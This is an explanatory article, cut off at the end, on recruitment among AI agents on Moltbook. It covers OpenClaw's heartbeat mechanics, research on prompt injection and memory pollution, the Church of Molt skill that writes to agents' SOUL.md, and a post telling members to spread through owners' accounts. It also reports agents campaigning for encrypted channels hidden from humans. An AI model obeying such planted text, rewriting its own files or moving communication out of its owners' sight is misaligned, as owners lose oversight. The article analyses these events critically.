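# Recruitment among AI agents on Moltbook, the AI-only social network

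## How Moltbook worked and how a post reached an agent

Moltbook is an internet forum, laid out like Reddit, that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026 and reserved for AI agents. Agents post, comment and vote, while people may only read. Within days, accounts had announced a religion called the Church of Molt, proposed private channels, and called on other agents to join them. Elon Musk saw the site as "the very early stages of the singularity", while others suspected that people had written the most striking posts. To judge whether agents recruited one another, it helps to know what happened between a post going up and another agent acting on it.

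An AI agent is a language model run by software that lets it use tools, keep files and act without a human prompt for each step. The model only turns text into more text. The software carries out any command in the model's output, such as fetching a page, writing a file or sending a message, and returns the result to the model as text.

Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger began in November 2025 as a weekend project for relaying WhatsApp messages. The program was first called Clawdbot, then became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw on 30 January (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*). OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through ordinary chat apps. The owner picks the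 model, which may be Anthropic's Claude, a model from OpenAI or DeepSeek, or one that runs locally.

Owners extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. ClawHub, the public registry, held more than 5,700 skills by early February.

### Joining and claiming

Agents joined Moltbook by installing a skill. The programmer Simon Willison quoted parts of its instruction file, skill.md, on 30 January in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026). The homepage gave owners one line to send their agent, which asked it to read skill.md on Moltbook's server and follow it. The file began with commands for downloading four files into the agent's skills folder. Further commands let the agent register an account, read and write posts, and create submolts, which are topic forums like Reddit's subreddits.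 After registering, the agent sent its owner a claim link, and the owner tweeted to prove ownership.

According to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, the agent now receives an access key along with the claim link, and the owner must now confirm an email address as well as post a code on X.

Registering an agent and claiming it were separate steps, and most accounts were registered but never claimed. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that registration took a single unauthenticated request to the site's API, the interface that programs use to send it commands. On 1 October 2026 Moltbook told Exame that it had 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified human owner. Nearly all the registrations date from the first three weeks, since Chen, Guan and colleagues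 (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, reported over 2.8 million in mid-February. Neither total measures how many agents were active. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts, which is a better basis for judging how far an invitation travelled.

It is harder to say how many people were behind the accounts. Weidener and colleagues report that researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 owners behind the first 1.5 million agents, and that nothing stopped one agent from registering hundreds of thousands of accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues looked only at claimed accounts and found that, of 106,916 X handles linked to agents, just eight controlled more than one agent. They conclude that there were no bot farms and that each agent had its own human.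 The data are weak evidence for this, because the claiming tweet ties an agent to an X account and one person can open several. Of these handles, 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, and the median follower count across the whole set was zero.

### One post, step by step

When an account posts a call to join a group, an agent running on someone else's laptop has to wake up and fetch the post, because nothing pushes it to the agent.

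A timer in OpenClaw, called the heartbeat, wakes the agent. An appendix to *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or an hour for some set-ups with Anthropic's models. At each beat, the software sends the model a prompt telling it to read HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in the agent's folder. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* that the model receives this prompt much as it would receive a message from its owner, and in the same session as the owner's conversation. By default, the chat window shows none of this.

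Moltbook's skill adds one item to the checklist. If enough time has passed since the last visit, the agent fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server, follows its instructions, and records the time. In February the file contained an eight-step routine that included checking the feed and optionally commenting or posting. Moltbook's operators could change what tens of thousands of agents did by editing this one file. Willison immediately warned of the risk to owners if someone hijacked the site.

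The agent then asks the API for posts, which Moltbook can rank as Hot, New or Top. Votes influence the ranking, and moderators can pin or feature a post. If no request returns our invitation, it never reaches the model, so it matters where its author posted it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 63.4% of all posts in a single submolt, m/general, the only one named in the code examples in Moltbook's instruction files. An invitation in one of the thousands of tiny submolts probably had few readers. Agents could also send one another invitations in private messages.

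A post in a popular feed could get a comment within a minute even if every agent visited only occasionally and no human was watching the site. Moltbook's homepage showed 32,912 agents on 30 January. If each had visited once every four hours, at evenly spread times, the site would have received about 137 visits a minute. The true figure was lower, because many registered agents surely never came back.

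Once fetched, the invitation enters the model's context, the body of text from which the model produces its next output. It has company there. OpenClaw builds the opening part of the context from files in the agent's folder, among them:

- SOUL.md, which holds the agent's persona
- MEMORY.md, which holds its long-term notes
- USER.md, which describes the owner
- AGENTS.md, which sets out rules of behaviour.

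The context also includes the earlier conversation, either in full or as a summary. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), which examined OpenClaw's source code, found that every call to the model includes SOUL.md, which has sections for core truths, boundaries and "vibe", and that nothing outside the model enforces those boundaries. The owner's rule and the stranger's invitation both reach the model as text, and the model has to infer which one carries authority. In a prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing text where an agent will read it, to get the agent to obey it as an instruction.

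Next the model produces an output, and the software acts on it. The agent may reply, upvote, write a new post or do nothing. It may also act outside the site. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) stresses that OpenClaw agents can edit local files, install skills from outside sources and run commands on the owner's machine. OpenClaw can run these commands in an isolated environment, but only if the owner switches it on. If the model finds nothing that needs the owner's attention, it returns a set phrase, which the software discards, and the owner may never learn that the agent read the invitation.

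How long a post can influence an agent depends on what the agent saved. The text can stay in the session transcript for a while, where it can affect the answer to the owner's next question. When the transcript grows too long, the software condenses it, and in some configurations a model first selects which parts to keep in long-term memory. The agent can also write to MEMORY.md or rewrite SOUL.md on its own initiative. Both files load again at the start of the next session, so a line the agent adds to SOUL.md will be included in every later call. An agent that only comments "count me in" may have forgotten doing so by the following day.

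Zhang and colleagues measured how often claims in posts entered agents' long-term memory and influenced their later behaviour. They used a private replica of Moltbook and the OpenClaw version of 24 January, four days older than Moltbook, and planted misleading posts about software security, finance and academic references. Across conditions, routine saving carried the claims into long-term memory at rates of up to 91%, and influence on behaviour in later sessions reached 76%. The study tested false information rather than calls to join something, but it shows that a stranger's post can reach an agent's permanent notes. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* quotes two researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks on a more malicious use of this route, in which an attacker plants harmless-looking fragments in an agent's memory that only later combine into a working instruction.

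Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. This is wrong about OpenClaw, and Moltbook's installation text asked the agent to record its last visit "in memory". Most agents might still have saved little of what they read on the site, but posts alone do not show what an agent wrote to its files.

### How often agents looked

Sources disagree on how often agents checked Moltbook. In the site's first days, Schlicht said they checked in about every 30 minutes. The installation text that Willison copied on 30 January gave an interval of four hours or more, and Weidener and colleagues report about four hours.

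Much of the confusion comes from mixing up two intervals. OpenClaw woke the agent every half hour by default, but under the Moltbook item on its checklist, the agent was to visit only if four hours had passed. Schlicht may have had the half-hour interval in mind. Moltbook later shortened the four-hour interval to 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, date that change to 5 February 2026. The documentation still recommended 30 minutes when Exame checked in October.

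*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) uses the heartbeat to separate human from automated posting, on the reasoning that an agent left alone posts at regular intervals and human prompting disrupts them. The paper is dated 7 February, so most of the posts it could draw on come from the period when the heartbeat ran every four hours.

Owners did not have to follow either number. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook, replaced the standard checklist with its own and scheduled a session every 20 minutes, which came to roughly 400 sessions per agent in a week. Sessions that hit a resource or rate limit were restarted by hand. Such variation in schedules may be one reason an early study by Eziz, summarised by Weidener and colleagues, found no reliable four-hour rhythm in Moltbook's posts. Pooled data could also hide a real rhythm,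 since agents that joined at different hours would wake at different hours.

The share of posts that drew at least one comment fell from 90.1% in the week before the change to more frequent visits to 32.0% in the week after. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to posts increasing faster than comments. Some of it must have another cause, because a wave of cryptocurrency spam hit the site in the same week. Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook later deleted 89% of the posts made on 9 February.

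### Where the owner comes in

The owner is involved in almost every step, choosing the model, deciding whether to install the Moltbook skill, and setting the timer. The owner can also write or rewrite SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md. 10a Labs calls this "delegated agency," meaning that software carries out instructions a person defined in advance. For example, an agent whose persona file makes it a prophet will preach on schedule without further instructions.

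Both the owner and the agent can edit files such as MEMORY.md, so a belief recorded there may come from the owner, from the agent's own notes or from a stranger's post that the agent read last week. The origin of a post is also hard to trace because the owner's chats and the agent's heartbeats share a session. If an owner spends the morning chatting with the agent about secret languages, that conversation stays in the context, and the agent may post about secret languages unasked at the noon heartbeat.

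Checklists influenced what agents did. Moltbook's instruction files encouraged upvoting from early on, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that it became a step in heartbeat.md only with a redesign around 1 March. The share of comments with an upvote then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The redesign also added an instruction not to post merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. This suggests that agents had made many of their earlier posts because the timer had gone off, although there are only four days of data after the change and some decline would be expected because the site was losing users. The custom checklist in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* went further, requiring agents to complete every step in every session. Because one step was replying to comments on their own posts, a reply from one of these agents is weak evidence that the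 commenter had persuaded it of anything.

Finally, an owner can simply tell the agent what to post, and a person holding an account's access key can post without any agent.

### Dates

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January | Schlicht opens Moltbook. |
| 31 January to early February | After a press report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent, Moltbook goes offline, resets every agent's access key and restarts. |
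| 5 February | The recommended interval between visits drops from four hours to 30 minutes. |
| 8 February | New agents face limits in their first 24 hours: 3 posts, 20 comments, 1 new submolt. |
| 25 February | The instruction file adds a puzzle meant to keep humans out. |
| About 1 March | Moltbook redesigns heartbeat.md and makes replies to activity on an agent's own posts the top priority. |
| 10 March | Meta buys Moltbook for an undisclosed sum and takes the team into its Superintelligence Labs. |
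| 1 October | Moltbook reports 2.92 million registered and 214,000 verified agents. |

The limits of 8 February restricted what new agents could do. New agents averaged 32.9 actions on their first day before the limits and 4.0 afterwards, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. Almost all of the drop was in comments, which are the obvious way to invite other agents in their own threads. The famous calls to join date from the site's first days, before the limits took effect.

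### Four questions about any invitation

An invitation here means a post or message that asks other agents to join, adopt or do something. Moltbook had many of them. Whether one led to recruitment among agents depends on the answers to four questions.

1. **Who wrote it?** An agent may have produced the invitation during a heartbeat, or it may be a human-prompted post, one that a person wrote or told the agent to write on that occasion. Between the two lies the agent that follows a persona its owner designed for preaching or selling.

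2. **Did the invited agent have a different owner?** If one person runs both accounts, that person is talking to himself through two programs. The registration figures make this a live possibility for any pair of accounts, claimed ones included.

3. **Was there uptake?** Uptake is an act by the invited agent that goes beyond a reply, such as installing a skill, joining a group or changing its own files. Replies are cheap on a site whose checklist asks for them. Joining a group may leave a public trace, but an edit to SOUL.md sits on the owner's computer, where outside researchers cannot see it.

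4. **Was there an onward invitation?** This is an invitation sent by an agent that was itself recruited. Without one, a movement grows only as far as its founder's own posts reach. With one, it could go on spreading after the founder had stopped posting, and an owner who had never heard of it could find his agent making converts.

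## The Church of Molt, from founding post to membership

On 30 January 2026, two days after Moltbook opened, an X user called rk wrote "my ai agent built a religion while i slept" and reported waking up to 43 "prophets". In rk's account, as relayed by the news site Refresher, the agent received access to Moltbook, founded the religion overnight, welcomed new members, discussed theology with them and blessed the congregation. If the account is accurate and the 43 include the founder, the agent recruited 42 others overnight.

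### The founding post

Li searched Moltbook's posts and comments for the religion's vocabulary. The earliest match was a post from 29 January at 20:40 UTC, which read, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." In the line of mock scripture that followed, a Claw reaches up from the depths and those who answer it become Crustafarians.

The church's imagery comes from the OpenClaw software, whose mascot is a lobster. Lobsters grow by molting, or shedding their shells. The program had been called Moltbot for only two days, so the joke behind the church's name was still new.

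By 20:40 the church already had a name, an opening line of scripture and a limit of 64 prophets, which gave readers a reason to hurry. One seat was taken, presumably by the founder.

The timing is relevant to rk's story. The post went up at 20:40 UTC, which was 12:40 in California, 15:40 in New York, 21:40 in Berlin and 02:10 the next morning in Delhi. An owner in India could easily have been asleep by then, but an owner in the United States was probably awake. An American owner could still have gone to bed some hours later and woken up to 43 prophets.

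The Church of Molt gained 42 converts in about a day. This was fast but did not take much persuasive power, because about one in 780 of the nearly 33,000 agents then on the site had to join.

### Tenets, scripture and website

The church had five tenets. The user molteper, in *Church of Molt*, the listing of the church's skill on ClawHub, gives them in this form:

1. "Memory is Sacred": an agent should preserve what matters.
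2. "Question Your Purpose": an agent can serve without erasing itself.
3. "Serve Without Subservience": the owner is a partner, and the agent is no one's property.
4. "Build Meaningful Artifacts": an agent should leave traces of itself.
5. "The Molt is Coming": growth comes from shedding the old.

The creed had changed by the time of this listing, which leaves out "the shell is mutable", one of the five tenets Refresher reported. The line still appears next to "The Heartbeat is Prayer" in Open Skill Index's *aria-memeothy*, a page about a skill that another developer's project uses to join the church.

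These lines use religious language to describe the heartbeat that wakes an agent and the files that outlast its conversations. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, an analysis of Moltbook's first nine days, found that the religion treated consciousness as a kind of molting, looked to backups of SOUL.md for survival, and worshipped a lobster god named Lorb.

Such a creed had a large potential audience, since about one in eight posts in the same data (12.88%) touched on consciousness and agency, the church's main subject. The first tenet, that memory is sacred, may also have helped the religion last, because it gave agents a reason to write things down, including their own membership.

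Members also wrote a shared scripture, which Fortune (2026) called "The Book of Molt" and the skill's listing calls the Great Book. The radio station WJR (2026) credited the Book of Molt to an agent called RenBot. If RenBot belonged to someone other than rk, a second owner's agent helped build the religion early on, although the credit doesn't show what RenBot's owner had asked it to do.

An early copy of the Church of Molt website has counters for prophets, congregation and verses, and a section for the 64 prophets. It also has scripture that it attributes to AI prophets across the network, and two one-line commands for joining. The site advertises an official cryptocurrency token, "$CRUST". Anyone who held the token had a financial reason to want the religion to grow, whether or not an agent had started it.

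### What joining did to an agent

An early version of the Church of Molt skill registered a newcomer as a prophet "if seats remain" and otherwise as a member of the congregation. By the time of the later listing, all 64 prophet seats were full, and newcomers became "Devout Crustafarians".

In the version that molteper published, joining works as follows:

1. The agent or its owner installs the skill and runs a script, join.sh.
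2. The script contacts the church's server, registers the agent and submits a first verse to the Great Book. Membership requires this verse.
3. The server returns an access key, which the script stores on the owner's computer for submitting more verses.
4. The script creates a SOUL.md file or adds to the existing one, and writes a second file about the initiation to the agent's memory folder.

The last step makes joining a much bigger commitment than subscribing to a submolt. Once in SOUL.md, the church's text is present when the agent sorts its owner's email as well as when it visits Moltbook.

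*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study of ideas that spread from one agent to another, describes a more drastic change, in which the installation command overwrites SOUL.md and the agent's memory with the church's own version. A security scan on the ClawHub listing found only that the script creates files or appends to them. The study and the scan may have examined different versions of the skill. Overwriting removes the original persona and any rules of conduct the owner had put there, while appending leaves them in place beside the new text.

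The scan rated the skill benign "with high confidence" but advised owners to read the scripts before running them. A later copy of the listing, ClawHub's *Church of Molt*, warns of "sensitive or high-impact capabilities" and shows an audit result of "Suspicious".

None of the four steps needs a language model. The joining script uses two ordinary command-line tools, and a person can run it by typing one line. The required verse need not come from an agent either. Setting a custom verse is optional, and the scan calls this setting an override, which implies that the script has a stock verse. An entry in the Great Book therefore shows that someone ran the script, but not that an agent read an invitation, thought it over and composed a verse in reply.

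This makes the third of the four questions, about uptake, harder to answer. The church asked agents to install a skill and change SOUL.md. Both acts count as uptake, but only if the invited agent performed them, and the church's register looks the same if an owner read about the religion on X and typed the command.

### The call to the 45

The church's most explicit attempt at recruitment was a post titled "A Call to the 45", with the instruction to "Spread the Clawspel", a pun on gospel. Papadopoulos and colleagues reproduce it. "The 45" were most likely the church's prophets at the time. The number is just above the 43 that rk reported and well short of 64, so the call probably came soon after rk's post on X.

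In the call, the author asked agents that had already joined to bring in others through Discord servers, Slack workspaces, Twitter, other agent communities and "your human's social networks". The last of these meant preaching through their owners' personal accounts.

It also named the agents to look for. A member that saw another agent asking about memory, identity or purpose should treat the question as an opening, talk about the church and invite the agent "to molt". Members were to pass on four things:

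- questions, such as what agents should hold sacred
- the address of the website
- the command that installs the skill
- a line of theology, "The shell must be shed".

Anticipating criticism, the author tells members to spread the word "Not as spam" and ends the post by calling the work ministry rather than marketing.

An agent that followed these instructions would be sending onward invitations in the full sense, and with the install command it could take a stranger from a conversation to a changed SOUL.md in one step. Some members may never have seen the instructions, because they were in a post, and an agent that had joined through the website would see them only if the post appeared in its feed.

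The skill itself had a milder equivalent, at least in the later version. In one ritual, a member says "Say it with me" to another, and both recite the five tenets. Another ritual is a "Claw Dance" for greeting new members, which agents may also show to their owners. Both rituals spread the church's language, but the first is meant for existing members, and neither asks outsiders to install anything.

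### Counting the members

The figures for membership come from different places and count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | Prophets by 30 January | rk's post on X, relayed by Refresher |
| 64 | Prophets, all seats | The church's own claim, relayed by WJR |
| More than 500 | Members of the congregation | The church's own claim, in molteper's listing |
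| At least 558 | Crustafarians | The page on Open Skill Index |
| 2,700 | Downloads of the skill | ClawHub's counter |
| 51 | Subscribers to the submolt by 5 February | Zhang, Mei and colleagues |
| 153 | Posts in connection with Crustafarianism's submolt by 5 February | Zhang, Mei and colleagues |

The church's own numbers are the hardest to check. The skill can register an agent without Moltbook credentials, so a seat on the church's server may not correspond to a Moltbook account, and one person could have filled several seats. The second question, whether the invited agents had different owners, therefore remains open for almost every prophet.

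ClawHub's download counter doesn't help much either, because crawlers, security scanners and curious people all download skills. The listing shows 2,700 downloads and two unlabeled numbers, "3 current" and "4 all-time". If these count installations that ClawHub could confirm, very few downloads led to a confirmed installation. There could still be a congregation of 500, because the website also offered an install script that bypassed the registry.

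The submolt is the best outside evidence of the church's size. Its 153 posts made up about 0.1% of all posts in the data. It had 51 subscribers, which was fewer than one in 500 agents and fewer than the number of prophet seats. It was still fairly busy by Moltbook's standards, since half of all submolts with any posts were active for less than two hours.

Zhang, Mei and colleagues count Crustafarianism among 50 religious submolts and write that religion on Moltbook emerged "organically". Their evidence is a tally of keywords, posts and subscribers, which would be the same if owners had told their agents to start religions. They leave open whether the agents shared a belief or reproduced patterns from their training data. The 50 submolts are also weak evidence of 50 religious groups, because 47.3% of all submolts became inactive within an hour of creation.

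Li used search terms to estimate how much of Moltbook's content was about the religion. Matches fell from 0.51% of content before the site went offline on 31 January to 0.18% after it restarted on 3 February. Some of the terms, such as "prophet" and "the claw", can appear in posts unrelated to the church, and spammers on the site often posted about a token called CLAW. Another term, "crustafariani", matches "Crustafarianism" but misses "Crustafarian". The percentages are therefore a better guide to the direction of the change than to the amount of content about the church.

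Interest in the church, measured as a share of the site, fell by almost two thirds within days. A share can also fall because the rest of the site grows. Moltbook had reset every agent's access key, so a convert whose owner never reconnected it stopped posting, even if its SOUL.md still expressed the church's beliefs.

The strongest evidence that another owner took up the church comes from outside Moltbook. Open Skill Index lists Aria, an agent project by a developer with the username Najia-afk, which has its own skill for the church. The skill lets Aria submit prophecies and sacred art, read the Great Book and look up the prophets. Writing it took more effort than running join.sh, so somebody was interested in the church, either seriously or as a joke. It is unclear from the page whether Aria asked for the skill after reading an invitation or the developer decided to add it.

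### Whether members brought in others

Papadopoulos and colleagues examined posts collected up to 18 March, looking for ideas that agents had passed on to one another. They first removed a large token-spam campaign, which halved the collection to about 700,000 posts. Next, they used keywords and a language model to find about 2,000 posts meant to get agents to spread something, and grouped these with other posts that had the same links, unusual names or wording. They found that agents on Moltbook did not generally pass such ideas on, and treated only the church as a possible exception.

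Even there, one agent wrote most of the posts. Other accounts contributed more than in any other case, and they stayed active for a while after the main poster slowed down, "though not much", as the researchers put it. If members had been converting other members, the posting should have depended less and less on its most active author, but it declined soon after that author slowed down.

The clearest sign that other agents passed the invitation on would be posts repeating the install command, as requested in the call. Papadopoulos and colleagues found fewer than ten such posts by other agents, which is very few for a claimed membership of more than 500.

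The count could understate or overstate recruitment. It covers only posts that include the command, so it omits members that just linked to the website or praised the church. Much of what the call requested would also have happened on Discord, in Slack or in private messages, which a collection of Moltbook posts doesn't include. Some of the few posts counted may have come from accounts that belonged to the founder's owner, or from agents whose owners had told them to post the command.

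The call had asked members to answer agents that raised the right questions, and such answers would appear as comments. Li found that, on average across six viral topics including this one, 91% of matching content was in top-level posts and only 9% in replies. This looks more like broadcasting than recruiting agents individually. The 9% is probably too low, because Li's collection held only 11.6% of the comments made in the period.

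Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the results were poor because the files the skill wrote into an agent's folder were not designed to make the agent recruit, or did not work as intended. In their experiments, ideas died out unless the text explicitly told each agent to pass them on. A new Crustafarian would therefore have had the creed in every session but no instruction to spread it.

They also point out that the church went viral among people. Someone who read about it in the news could visit the website and sign up an agent, which would then appear as a convert even though no other agent had spoken to it. The first 43 prophets are therefore more informative than the later ones, because they joined before rk's post on X could have attracted anyone. However, the number 43 comes from that same post.

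### Two readings of the founder

Published sources differ on who wrote the invitation. According to rk, the agent acted alone. Li classifies the religion as probably seeded by a human because the founding account posted at irregular intervals, the text reads like a human joke, and the topic declined after the restart.

Irregular posting is common, which weakens the timing evidence. Li puts 54.8% of the accounts with enough posts to classify in the two irregular categories, so the founder's account shares this trait with most of them. The classification also describes an account's whole posting history, so it cannot show whether a person ordered the post of 20:40 on 29 January.

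On style, Li argues that the absurd framing, exact numbers and quasi-religious language bear "the hallmarks of human creative composition". This is the weakest of the three grounds, because language models readily produce solemn, scripture-like text. In one experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a coding agent exposed to an invented ideology ended up with the lines "Order endures. Discipline prevails." in its memory file. The founding post's tone is therefore not evidence that a person wrote it, though a person may well have.

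When Moltbook restarted, the reset of access keys forced owners to step in, and Li reasons that topics that then faded had depended on human effort. Li's rule labels a topic as probably human-seeded if its first author was irregular or its share fell by more than half. Five of the six topics fell by more than half, including the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's own instruction file and therefore exempts from the rule. The phrase's share fell by a factor of 3.93, compared with 2.88 for Crustafarianism. If a phrase that agents took from the site's instructions could fall that steeply, Crustafarianism's smaller drop cannot establish that people were behind the church. Li also acknowledges having no posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous on which to test the method.

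The case for rk's version is no better documented. It rests on the owner's word, and the press coverage adds little. Refresher cites the Guardian for the story of the sleeping owner, but that story comes from rk's post. The same article also repeats the claim that the bots drew up their principles "without human supervision", which only the owner was in a position to make. However many outlets carry the story, its only source is the owner, who has an interest in the agent seeming remarkable.

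Both readings can be partly true. An owner might tell an agent to start a religion on Moltbook and find members, or write a prophet's persona into SOUL.md, and then go to bed. The agent could write the tenets, greet the converts and build the website by itself overnight. In that case, rk slept through the work, but the idea came from a person. The founding post would be human-prompted if rk had asked for it that evening, and somewhere between a human's post and an agent's own if it grew out of a standing persona.

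In *Let There Be Claws*, a network analysis of Moltbook's first twelve days, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) name Crustafarianism as an example of a viral template. They say public traces alone are not enough to determine how much was human prompting and how much was the agent.

The agent's logs could settle most of the dispute. OpenClaw's session transcript would show whether the prompt before the founding post was a heartbeat or a message from rk, and what that message asked for. A copy of SOUL.md from 29 January would show whether the agent already had a prophet's persona. The command history would show who registered the website's address, which normally requires a means of payment. Because rk could edit these files before releasing them, a careful check would compare them with the model provider's records. Without such material, neither rk nor Li can show whether somebody gave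 the agent the idea.

The same gap exists for the 63 prophets who followed. Each agent joined either after reading a post or because its owner told it to, and the only record of which is on the owner's computer.

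## Invitations to private channels, joint projects and token schemes

Joining the Church of Molt changed a file that influences everything an agent does. Most of the many other invitations on Moltbook required less. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites Manik's finding that 18.4% of posts contained action-inducing language. That share must include ordinary advice as well as recruitment, since a tip about passwords also urges the reader to act. Some invitations were to talk in private, others to work on something together, and others to create or promote cryptocurrency tokens.

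### Private channels

The best-known advocate of private channels was eudaemon_0, also one of the best-connected accounts on Moltbook. Price and colleagues mapped who commented on whose posts and ranked the accounts by PageRank, a measure that rises with the number of commenters an account attracts and the attention those commenters attract themselves. eudaemon_0 ranked first. It received comments from 423 other agents and commented on posts by 401, so its invitations had a large audience by the site's standards.

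In its post "The humans are screenshotting us", eudaemon_0 complained that people were sharing the agents' conversations elsewhere. It also campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, secure against "humans watching the feed", while insisting that it did not want secrecy. It promoted a messaging app called ClaudeConnect. The app's maker was eudaemon_0's owner, according to *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten survey of the site after its first weekend. Alexander called the campaign "less a story about AI rebellion than one about excessive AI loyalty", and thought the owner might have directed some of it personally.

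Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* reported that several agents suggested creating an end-to-end encrypted platform out of people's sight, and that one claimed to have built it already. If that agent was eudaemon_0, it left out its owner's part in building the platform.

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and receiver's devices can read it. OpenClaw agents normally run on their owners' devices, and OpenClaw stores session transcripts there. Encryption can therefore keep a conversation off the public feed, but owners can still read the transcripts.

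AI-Noon is the one possible case of another owner's agent using ClaudeConnect. Its owner, an Indonesian named Ainun Najib, used it to remind his family of prayer times, and on Moltbook it commented in the manner of a Muslim jurist. eudaemon_0 apparently picked up two concepts from it, *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show), and kept bringing them up. It wrote that it had learned more about ikhlas in a "private conversation" with AI-Noon. Astral Codex Ten guesses that AI-Noon had agreed to use ClaudeConnect, and that the app kept AI-Noon's messages permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt.

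What happened can be explained without either part of the guess, because Moltbook had its own private messages and a note in eudaemon_0's MEMORY.md would also have brought the concepts back in every session. If the guess is right, ClaudeConnect had one known outside user, and the invited agent influenced the agent that had invited it.

### The agent-only language

Platformer describes the proposals for an "agent-only language" as a response to the complaint about screenshots. It is unclear how many agents made these proposals, partly because some of the most widely shared screenshots of Moltbook showed posts that never existed or that came from people's marketing accounts.

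Li traced the origins of six viral topics and rated the secret-language theme "mixed", meaning that the evidence did not settle whether people or agents had kept it going. The theme's share of content fell by about a third, from 0.75% before the shutdown of 31 January to 0.48% after the restart. This was the smallest drop of the six, and Li suggests that agents partly sustained the theme among themselves. Li could not classify the posting times of the first account to raise it, so that account provided no further evidence.

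Li's search terms found posts *about* a secret language. Posts written in one would not have matched, so the 0.48% says nothing about use.

There is no sign that agents adopted such a language. Li, Ma and colleagues examined 122,438 posts from Moltbook's first week and found that 88.8% were in English and 4.2% in simplified Chinese. Their software assigns each post to a known human language, so it could not have detected an invented one. But only 11.2% of the posts were classified as non-English, so a new language is unlikely to have been in wide public use.

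A secret language would also be hard to start on an open forum. An agent can read an invented vocabulary only if the key is in its context, and a key posted where any agent can fetch it is also available to people. The founders would first need a private channel to share the key, and they could write in English there instead.

### Joint projects

The largest documented call for agents to build something came from Circle, the company that issues USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. On 3 February, in *OpenClaw USDC Hackathon on Moltbook* (2026), Circle announced a programming contest in which agents would submit projects, vote on the outcome and move money on a blockchain. The contest ran until 8 February. Tay, in *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon*, lists three tracks: commerce between agents, OpenClaw skills, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain).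 There were no human judges, and prizes totalled $30,000 in USDC.

Circle counted 204 submissions to the contest and 1,851 votes. In the sample that Price and colleagues collected, the contest's submolt, m/usdc, had no comments before 4 February. From then until 8 February, its median share of daily comments was 3.19%.

Circle called the results mixed because most posts broke the contest's rules. Many entries lacked the tag that Circle required in the title, and one agent wrote the tag correctly but put it in the wrong place. These mistakes suggest that agents wrote the entries, since a person competing for $30,000 would probably have checked the title. They don't show that the agents entered on their own initiative, because an agent whose owner told it to enter would have made the same mistakes.

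The contest is good evidence of uptake, because accounts did the work that a post had asked for. It is weaker evidence of agents working together, because the entries competed with one another. Agents of different owners jointly produced only the vote that decided who received the money. Tay singles out an entry called ClawRouter, which let agents make USDC transactions by themselves, but a single agent and its owner could produce a successful entry.

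A call that offered no prize did much worse. An agent named ClaudeAlliance proposed a strike against the companies that supply the models. Agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours, provisionally on 1 March. When Astral Codex Ten described the plan, two other agents, DialecticalBot and DialecticClawd, had offered to join, and eudaemon_0 was watching without committing itself. Alexander wrote that even a small strike would move him towards treating Moltbook as "interestingly 'real'". No other offers to join are known, and the two agents would normally have needed their owners' help to take part, because the owner picks the model and pays for access to it.

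Most projects got less far. Three days in, Alexander found Moltbook already "a graveyard of abandoned projects". Usually only the agent that had announced a project took part in it. A few projects attracted one or two offers of help, but nothing came of them. One agent proposed a study but never planned it or returned to it. A marketplace where agents could hire people for small tasks attracted neither agents nor people. Some projects produced working websites, including imitations of 4Chan and Shopify, but all the ones Alexander had seen seemed to have a person behind them.

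He attributes the failures to the models' limits. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person four hours. A person can found a movement and write its manifesto in four hours, but building the movement takes longer. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the measure covers single tasks, and an agent with good notes in MEMORY.md can return to a project at every heartbeat. A simpler explanation may be that few agents wrote the project down.

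The best example of two owners' agents achieving something together is minor. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* relays a tweet by Najib, AI-Noon's owner, saying that his agent had met another Indonesian's agent and made an introduction. As with the founding of the Church of Molt, the only evidence is an owner's account.

### Measuring cooperation across the site

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for cooperation in an archive covering 90,704 active agents between 28 January and 20 February. The agents had no assigned common task, so the researchers searched 60,045 technical threads for any that looked like joint work. A thread qualified if it had at least three agents, five comments and one technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 threads, about one in 366, met these criteria.

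Each of these threads received a quality score *Q* between 0 and 1:

*Q* = 0.30 × code + 0.30 × comment quality + 0.20 × tests + 0.20 × valid syntax

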